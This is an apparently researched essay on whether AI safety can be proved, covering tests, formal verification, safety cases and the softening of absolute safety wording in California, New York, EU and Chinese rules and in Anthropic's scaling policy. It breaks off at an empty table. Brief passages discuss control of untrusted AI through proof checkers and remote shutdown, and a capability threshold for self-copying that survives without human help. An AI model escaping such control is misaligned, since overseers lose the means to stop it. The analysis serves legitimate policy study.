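Engineering history supports Stanovsky and colleagues on the value of theory. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood bridges better. But Stanovsky and colleagues overstate their case when they write that we can't be certain about deep learning "to any extent". The rule of three can be applied without knowing why a system works, as long as the trials resemble its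 use. If a company drew 3 million real requests at random and the toy handled all of them properly, that would be good evidence about next week's requests, though not about requests from someone trying to trick it. Their criticism applies best to fixed sets of test questions, which developers can end up fitting their models to, and to situations unlike any in the test.

They also argue that mathematical proof can't fill the gap. Even proving that a language model will always start its sentences with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet engineers routinely solve practical problems of this type when they check chip designs. A developer who needed that guarantee could also add a few lines of code that capitalise the first letter of each sentence before the user sees it. Those lines would be easy to prove correct without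 understanding the model. This approach doesn't work for harmful advice, because nobody can write a short program that recognises it.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators sort AI by use. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the system and answer for its decisions. For uses such as games and spam filters, a warning label would be enough. This avoids asking for guarantees that nobody can give, but safety then depends on a human supervisor, who may approve everything without looking. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research into it. The oversight requirement would also apply however well a system performed, so a diagnostic program that made far fewer mistakes than doctors would still need a doctor's approval.

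### What a formal guarantee would cover

Some researchers think developers should build AI differently, so that its safety can be proved. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules. People would keep control of the rules, and AI could write the programs and proofs but not the software that checks the proofs. The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One program that can check proofs from almost any branch of mathematics is only 300 lines long, so people could trust a proof even from an AI system they didn't trust.

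Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the broader proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a proven upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk the specification allows, so the proposal can support a risk threshold as well as a zero-risk standard, despite the word "guaranteed" in its title.

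A program that calculates children's doses of a painkiller might have a specification that it must never recommend more than the maximum in an official table for the child's weight. In the world model used for the proof, the table is right and parents enter the correct weight. A proof would cover every weight that anyone could enter, which no test could do, and the chance of an overdose would be exactly zero within the model. But if a parent entered a weight of 40 pounds as 40 kilograms, the proof would still be valid and the program would recommend more than twice the safe dose.

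The developer could make the world model more cautious by assuming that parents might enter any weight. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict. The model would list everything people might do, and the proof would have to hold in every case. But if any weight entered might be wrong, the program can safely recommend only the dose for the smallest baby, which is too low for most children. A broader guarantee may therefore leave the system able to do less, and in the extreme case the result is the same as a ban.

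Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model add up. If the model has at most a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

If a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the chance of no errors is about 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. The developer also has to justify that error rate. If the only evidence is a comparison of the model's predictions with reality, the rule of three requires 3 million predictions, all correct.

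Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that people can analyse formally and that have measurable errors. It cites early results for parts of this plan, but nobody has built such a model of anything as complicated as a hospital.

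*On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already argued that such guarantees are impossible in principle. It claims that nobody could prove a system safe even if it was, partly because physicists may revise the laws that the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate enough for today's AI systems, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies are convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen.

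Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest claim, that provable safety is the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This argument holds for a mathematical model of a computer. But a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Real computers also differ from that model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers have broken into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

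### Cheaper proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work. The amount of work needed has since fallen sharply, at least in mathematics. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, recalls that 15 people once spent six years putting the Feit–Thompson theorem into a form that a computer could check. That theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of the whole classification in 24 days.

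The cost of computer-checked proof is still falling. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that AI agents took 11 days in 2026 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), published two months later, reports that a newer model did it again in 28.7 hours. The second effort was faster partly because it used 1,000 agents instead of dozens, and it started with 47 results from the earlier proof. But its agents also wrote only a third as much text, which is a better measure of cost than elapsed time.

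These results greatly weaken the objection that formal proof takes too much skilled labour. They also weaken the claim, which *On Controllability of AI* quotes with approval, that people will probably never prove anything important about extremely complex systems. Axiom's proof is 43 million lines long, and a computer has checked every line.

Cheaper proofs don't make it easier to specify what should be proved, however. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Even so, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its agents had proved the same statement as the one in the standard library of checked mathematics. A statement such as "this system never gives harmful advice" has no agreed version to compare with. Experts also overlook mistakes in long documents. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments for the classification,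 which mathematicians had relied on for decades, and a long safety specification would probably contain errors too.

Unlike the mathematicians' theorems, the statement that a current language model never gives harmful advice is almost certainly false, so no amount of computing power will prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro in effect accept this, since they expect that the systems we can prove safe will mostly not be neural networks. In their plan, developers would use AI to discover useful methods, then rewrite those methods as ordinary programs. Nobody has done this for anything like a modern chatbot.

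For now, making proofs easier to produce will help most with software whose purpose is easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the further examples of DNA-making machines that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that can be switched off remotely. A regulator could reasonably start to require proofs for such components, even though a proof for the whole AI system still isn't possible.

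### Safety cases

When neither tests nor proofs are enough, a company can combine them with other evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the system has to meet, the argument that it does, the evidence for the argument, and the conditions in which all this holds. The company has to persuade an independent reviewer, who assumes the system is unsafe until shown otherwise. Industries such as energy and transport began to use safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following design rules was enough.

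Test results can be used in such an argument. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a program that recognises stop signs on German streets. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the program could miss up to 148 and still meet its target, but it would fail a zero-risk standard if it missed even one.

Safety cases for catastrophic risks have to rely much more on argument. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, a company aims to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. To show this by observation alone, the company would need about 30 million years without such an event. It argues instead that its model lacks the abilities needed to cause one, and supports this with expert advice on which abilities matter, tests for those abilities, and attempts by outsiders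 to find problems. This argument could be wrong if the experts overlooked an ability or the tests missed one. The company also allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which it needs a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues present this only as a sketch and don't claim it would be good enough for a real system. They acknowledge that critics think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little evidence of how well they work, although most people who use them consider them effective. They also say nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future models with much more dangerous abilities. Still, a reviewer can challenge each step of a written argument, which is hard to do with a bare statement that a model has passed its tests.

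### Confidence in company frameworks

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. They argue that the companies already claim more confidence than their evidence supports, because none of the frameworks specifies how much residual risk the company would accept or how to estimate that risk.

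Collman and colleagues object that the companies write as if a test result were a fact about the model. Google DeepMind, for example, describes protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse". Collman and colleagues would insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the company would apply these protections only if its tests detected the danger.

The difference can be large. Suppose that a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that its test would detect this ability 80% of the time. If the test finds nothing and never gives false alarms, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

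(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

A framework that treats the clean result as a fact would let the company release the model without extra safeguards. If the company had to publish the 4.8% figure, it would also have to explain why that was acceptable.

Collman and colleagues also criticise the companies for leaving dangers they don't understand out of their policies. Anthropic's policy said that the risks of highly persuasive AI were not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. The same policy promised a compelling case that the company had examined every substantial threat. Collman and colleagues reasonably call persuasion an obvious counterexample. They would accept leaving it out if Anthropic could show that the risk was below some stated percentage.

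Any such percentage would be partly a guess, but Collman and colleagues reply that people can at least criticise a number, and the company can update it as it learns more. They also expect honest numbers to be high enough to discourage investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should continue. A company that thinks its risk is low could answer them by publishing its estimate.

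## What happened to absolute wording in AI laws

Nobody can currently prove that a general-purpose AI system is free of serious risk, so a law that demanded such proof would effectively ban these systems. Lawmakers in California, the European Union and China considered wording that sounded close to this demand. They softened most of it before their rules took effect, though their reasons differed.

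### SB 1047, from excluding a danger to taking care

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature debated in 2024, concerned only the largest AI models. At first it covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, about ten times as many as the most advanced models of the time, or that would probably perform as well as a model trained on that scale. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

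The table shows the bill's main test in four versions. It draws on two committee analyses, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and on the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

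| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| March | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, in order to claim an exemption |
| Early June | Provide "reasonable assurance" of the same thing, again to claim an exemption |
| Late June | Write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
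| August, as passed | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |

The March wording of SB 1047 was the strictest, but developers never had to meet it to build or release a model. Developers that could exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability were exempt from most of the bill's duties. Others could still train their models if they guarded them against theft, were able to shut them down and wrote a plan for testing them. They had to stop only if an "unreasonable risk" remained. The bill therefore tolerated some risk from the start and set a harder test for companies that wanted to skip the precautions. An April redraft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the harder test a "limited duty exemption".

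Few frontier companies could have honestly passed the harder test. The bill counted abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. A developer also had to decide before training, when it had no model to test, whether to claim the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

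That was an exaggeration, because a company could train a model without the exemption, test the finished model and then claim it. The company could also qualify before training if its model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous abilities. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that only a few organisations, perhaps three, would be building models that might fail this comparison.

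The Assembly committee nevertheless found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that didn't exist yet, and in June it removed the exemption. This took out the bill's most absolute phrase but didn't weaken the bill as a whole, because other amendments from the same committee made it stricter. The earlier text told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might only mean that they should try not to, so it replaced the wording with a clear prohibition. It also made outside audits compulsory from 2028.

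The August amendments weakened SB 1047. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Wiener also dropped a planned state agency for advanced models and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

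### The guarantee that the bill did not require

An earlier version of SB 1047 asked for reasonable assurance, which it stated "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but opponents often described the bill as a zero-risk standard. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) reports that they said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophic harm. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology rightly called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible", but the bill asked only for reasonable assurance when they wrote their letter. According to the Brookings article, the misrepresentation probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill.

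Both supporters and opponents of a rule can thus use zero-risk framing. Campaigners who demand a guarantee of zero risk want a strict law. Opponents can make a moderate bill look absurd by saying it demands the same guarantee, because most people who know the subject agree that nobody can give one. A legislator who trusted that description might vote against a bill they would have supported if they had read it.

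Some of the confusion was honest. The Assembly committee strongly supported SB 1047 and wrote that its requirements were "not onerous", yet its own analysis described developers as responsible for "guaranteeing" the safety of their models after other people had modified them. Under the June draft, responsibility passed to the other person only if they retrained the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For the smallest covered model, that was

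(3 × 10^25) / 10^26 = 30%

of the computing used to train it in the first place. The committee doubted that any developer could answer for so much retraining by strangers. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI's own statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, an outsider could start to change the model with about one 65-millionth of its original training data.

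A developer who read that analysis could reasonably worry about what "reasonable assurance" would mean in court. The bill ruled out certainty as the requirement, but it didn't specify whether 90% or 99.9% confidence would be enough. Brookings accepted that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more than "reasonable care" and was less well established in law, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. It expected the switch to reasonable care to produce less rigorous safety work and a clearer legal position.

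Critics also exaggerated the penalties. Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, because they had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. As Brookings points out, perjury in California means stating something you know to be false, so a mistaken prediction wouldn't count. Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway.

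### Why SB 1047 changed, and why it failed

The best explanation for the exemption's removal is that it was unworkable, since a committee that wanted the bill to pass agreed that the test came too early. This may also partly explain the move to reasonable care. Calvin's explanation fits what testing can show, though he worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present a concession as an improvement.

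The changes to enforcement look more like the result of lobbying. It was possible for the attorney general to fine a company for careless testing before anyone got hurt, and regulators in other industries do this routinely. According to Brookings, Anthropic asked for the limit on such cases, and the limit "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

Pressure from industry also narrowed the bill's trigger. After the legislature removed the clause about models with similar performance, a newly trained model had to pass 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, treats this as the change that severely weakened the bill. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, attributes the lost clause to political pressure and explains why the price condition mattered. Analysts at the Center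 for a New American Security had projected that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. That is a fivefold fall in five years, or about 28% a year. At a steady rate, the cost would drop below $100 million after

ln(155/100) / ln(1.38) ≈ 1.4 years.

From then on, a company could train a model of that size without any duties under the bill. The most expensive new models would still be covered, but cheaper ones that matched the dangerous models of 2024 would not. This change mattered more than the word "guarantee", which some opponents concentrated on, because it decided which companies would have to comply at all. The EPA's short list of hazardous air pollutants had the same gap in coverage.

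Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with certainty. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. An impossible standard was probably not the main obstacle, since the August amendments had left the bill requiring only reasonable care. Industry also objected to the costs, the legal liability and the effect on models that anyone can download, and these objections still applied to the milder version.

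### What California and New York enacted

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes it as the end of "a years-long lobbying battle". Most of its duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to 10% of a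 model's development cost, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A company could comply by publishing and following a framework that tolerated a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, but it would break the law if it promised to release nothing with a chance above one in a million and broke that promise. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less, although a framework that openly accepted a 1% chance would be hard to defend in public.

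Companies in California still owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, which the Senate Judiciary Committee listed among the state's existing rules in 2024. When California gave up the prohibition on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, it also gave up its best means of stopping a release in advance.

New York's legislature did pass such a prohibition in June 2025. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act "would bar model releases that pose certain risks" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), again defined as an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the prohibition. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but doesn't protect whistleblowers as SB 53 does.

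*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, follows developers' duty to hire outside evaluators through several of these bills. The first version of New York's bill included the duty, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. Both states now ask companies only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept the duty in SB 315, which it approved in 2026.

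Industry opposition is a better explanation than unworkability for why California and New York gave up on audits and why New York dropped its prohibition. Audits are workable, because companies can hire auditors and Illinois requires them to. The prohibition was probably workable too, since "unreasonable risk" is a familiar legal test. Pressure from Washington may also have contributed. President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court in the same month that Hochul signed the act. A shared standard also saves companies from meeting different rules in each state, which is an ordinary reason for compromise.

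There are reasonable arguments for this result. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS finds that the milder bills became law while the most demanding failed. It also reports that experts think even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. But CSIS calls the measures that everyone accepts a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they would be enough.

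### Training data and residual risk in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained two phrases that came closer to absolute standards than anything in SB 1047. Both applied to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a public benefit. Developers had to use training data that was "free of errors and complete" and eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each proposed changes before the three institutions agreed on a final text in 2024.

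| Text | Training data | Reducing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "free of errors and complete" | "as far as possible" |
| Council, 2022 | the same, but "to the best extent possible" | "as far as possible", for risks that developers can reasonably reduce |
| Parliament, 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose | "as far as technically feasible", for risks that developers can reasonably reduce |

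The demand for error-free data was unworkable. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and two colleagues checked ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for a decade to measure progress in image recognition. They estimated that about 6% of the labels in its 50,000-image validation set were wrong. Even after correcting those roughly 3,000 labels, a developer would have no way to show that the other 47,000 were all correct. For some data, people don't agree on what an error is, as when two doctors read the same scan differently.

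The politics of the change also suggest that the wording was the problem. Technology companies lobbied hard over the Act, but lobbying is a less likely explanation, because Parliament also dropped the demand for perfect data while trying to make the Act stricter in several other respects. For example, it proposed widening the definition of high-risk systems and requiring assessments of their effect on fundamental rights.

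"As far as possible" was a harder case, because it sounds sensible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that it is unworkable because there is always one more precaution to take. Suppose that a system for assessing benefit claims would wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year, and that each human reviewer catches half of the remaining mistakes. After ten reviewers, the number of wrongful refusals is

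1,000 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 1 a year.

A developer who took the phrase literally would have to add an eleventh reviewer, and then a twelfth, because each would still reduce the risk.

European law on medical devices already used the phrase "as far as possible". It tells manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse, but the Commission left that qualification out of the AI proposal. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to Britain's ALARP duty, which takes cost into account. A revised standard then required manufacturers to reduce risks without "room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep analysing costs but to "create a separate document for that purpose".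 Companies therefore continued to weigh money against safety under the strict reading, which encouraged them to hide this from the people checking their work.

In practice, certifiers accept "state of the art" safety measures as proof that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected them to do the same for AI, but found the idea close to circular, because the state of the art seems to mean whatever good companies already do. Those companies can change their practices for commercial reasons. In 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

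Fraser and Bello y Villarino instead want a test of reasonableness taken from negligence law. The test depends on how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost and how much less useful the precaution would make the activity. The cost matters to the public as well as to the company, because an expensive system may never reach the people it could help. Usefulness matters because the safest version of a product may be worthless, like a surgeon's electric cutting tool with its power turned down until it no longer works. The test can be stricter than it sounds, because it can keep a system off the market when its remaining risk outweighs its benefits, even if the maker has done everything it could.

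Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the objection that this leaves value judgements to engineers, whose employers profit from lenient answers. By using an absolute phrase, the regulator at least warns companies that it "will not tolerate cowboys". But someone still has to decide when to stop reducing risk. Under the Commission's wording, that would mostly be the technical bodies that write industry standards, which have little experience with human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would prefer regulators and affected groups to help decide, with uncertain cases settled in favour of caution. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise.

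The final Act goes only part of the way. A measure can be technically feasible and ruinously expensive, and the eleventh reviewer is both. Other passages point towards proportion, since the Act asks for "appropriate and targeted" measures and limits the duty to risks that a developer can reasonably reduce. But negotiators did not keep Parliament's requirement that remaining risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable, and they did not say how much cost is too much. The change looks like a compromise between the institutions, in which each could recognise some of its own words. It leaves much of the decision to the standards bodies, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino had feared. (The EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise makes companies define acceptable risk for themselves.)

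### China's demand for true and accurate output

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI. One article required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". Another made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. If a system produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again.

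No company could have met these demands, because language models produce plausible text and even the best ones sometimes invent facts. The draft also made no exception for fiction, so taken literally, it would have banned chatbots from writing stories.

The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final rules in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Companies now have to take "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truth and accuracy of training data. Both duties require effort rather than specific results. The final rules no longer include the three-month deadline, but companies must still correct the problem and report it. The rules no longer apply to systems that a company or university develops but doesn't offer to the public.

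A government standards committee later expressed the general duties as numbers. Its technical document of February 2024 describes tests that a company should run before offering a service to the public. The document became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
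| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the system should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the system should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A system can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass. The questions are designed to provoke such answers, so the system wouldn't necessarily fail as often in everyday use. The last test limits refusals, so a chatbot that refused every question would fail, even though it would never say anything illegal. Almost nothing remains of the original demand for truth, since only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unreliable content, and they apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

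Despite the pass rates, China's final rules still flatly prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms the country's image, and they hold the company responsible for what its system produces. Passing the test with 95% acceptable answers helps a company enter the market, but officials can still choose to punish it for a single unacceptable answer. American pesticide law also combines strict wording with a numerical limit, but a residue within that limit is legal.

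The demand for truth had to change because no company could meet it, but that can't be the whole explanation. Companies also can't guarantee that a language model will never produce a forbidden political statement, yet the authorities kept the absolute wording for political content and relaxed only the rule about truth, evidently because they cared more about political control. Competition probably mattered too. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and the final rules added support for innovation and a promise to give development and security equal weight. The government didn't publish its internal discussions, so outsiders can't say how much each motive counted.

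### Proposals in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order under which powerful models would go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe". Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model that April because it could find and exploit flaws in software. CSIS reports that the order, issued in June, created a voluntary scheme that lets companies give the government early access to their models. Hassett never explained what would count as proof, and officials didn't have to decide once participation was optional. The administration's general opposition to regulation explains the retreat at least as well as any difficulty with proof, because a compulsory test with a modest pass mark would have been workable.

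Senators from both parties were negotiating a stronger law by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. As described, the draft would impose a duty of care, backed by a government veto, without requiring proof that a model carries no risk. Much would depend on whether the government had to show that a model was unsafe or the company had to show that it was safe.

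A proposal from Anthropic drew the opposite criticism to the one made of SB 1047. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reports that the company had shown lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. The article's headline raises the question of whether 50 people could be put at risk before the government could step in, and critics said the draft would let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts".

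A threshold of this kind doesn't make deaths below it acceptable, because a company that carelessly killed ten people would still face lawsuits under ordinary law. California's SB 53 has had a threshold of 50 people since January, and it doesn't permit anyone to kill fewer. But the critics have a point about prevention. If the government may step in only above the threshold, it has to let a model that threatens ten people stay on the market, and their families can only sue afterwards.

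Opponents can thus use zero-risk framing to attack a stated number as well as a demand for assurance. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" are politically safer because they contain neither a guarantee nor a number, which may be one reason drafters keep using them.

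## What happened to company pledges of guaranteed safety

A company that promises more safety than the law requires can withdraw the promise without a legislature's approval. The best-known case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had never quite guaranteed safety, though it had done little to correct people who thought it had. When it dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026, several news outlets reported that it had given up such a guarantee.

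### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind. The original version, Anthropic (2023), covers only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

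Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure it well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to be able to steal it. Before Anthropic released one, experts had to try and fail to get dangerous help from it. If the company wasn't ready in time, it would pause training or delay the release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

Anthropic also planned a safety margin. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that only just avoided a warning at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which is

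4 × 1/6 = 2/3

of the dangerous amount. This margin was precise on paper, but nobody could measure it. Anthropic (2026), a public history of the policy, includes an admission from October 2024 that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that the company's methods could not predict it with confidence. The next version of the policy dropped the figure.

The 2023 policy came closest to a zero-risk standard in its summary, where Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model until thorough testing "finds no risk of catastrophe". The detailed requirement was looser, because it only called for experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic without getting information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. A model that gave slight help could pass, as could one with a weakness the experts missed. Anthropic acknowledged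 in the same document that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of a model's abilities.

Anthropic's pledge also had an escape clause. In 2023, it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and under a footnote, Anthropic could not justify a catastrophic risk from its own models by pointing to other companies' models that posed one. Anthropic widened the clause in 2024, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. It could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, a condition that an ordinary competitor could meet.

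### How people came to see the pledge as a guarantee

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarizes the 2023 pledge as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This standard tolerates some risk without setting a numerical limit. But Semafor reported in 2026 that Anthropic had promised to stop training at a particular threshold unless it could be "certain" that the AI would be safe. TIME described the pledge as a guarantee given in advance. Futurism also used the word "guarantee", but only for the claim that the company had safeguards in place that met its own standards.

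The two readings differ on whether Anthropic pledged to have adequate safeguards or to prevent all harm. Under Futurism's reading, Anthropic could check its safeguards against its standards and go ahead with some residual risk. Under Semafor's, the pledge would in effect have banned training any model that crossed the threshold.

Anthropic itself helped exaggerate its safety pledge, whereas opponents did most of the exaggerating about California's SB 1047. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company probably gained from this impression, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that many employees joined because Anthropic was known for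 responsible practices.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

The table compares the policy just before and after the rewrite of 24 February 2026. It draws on Williams and Freund and on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
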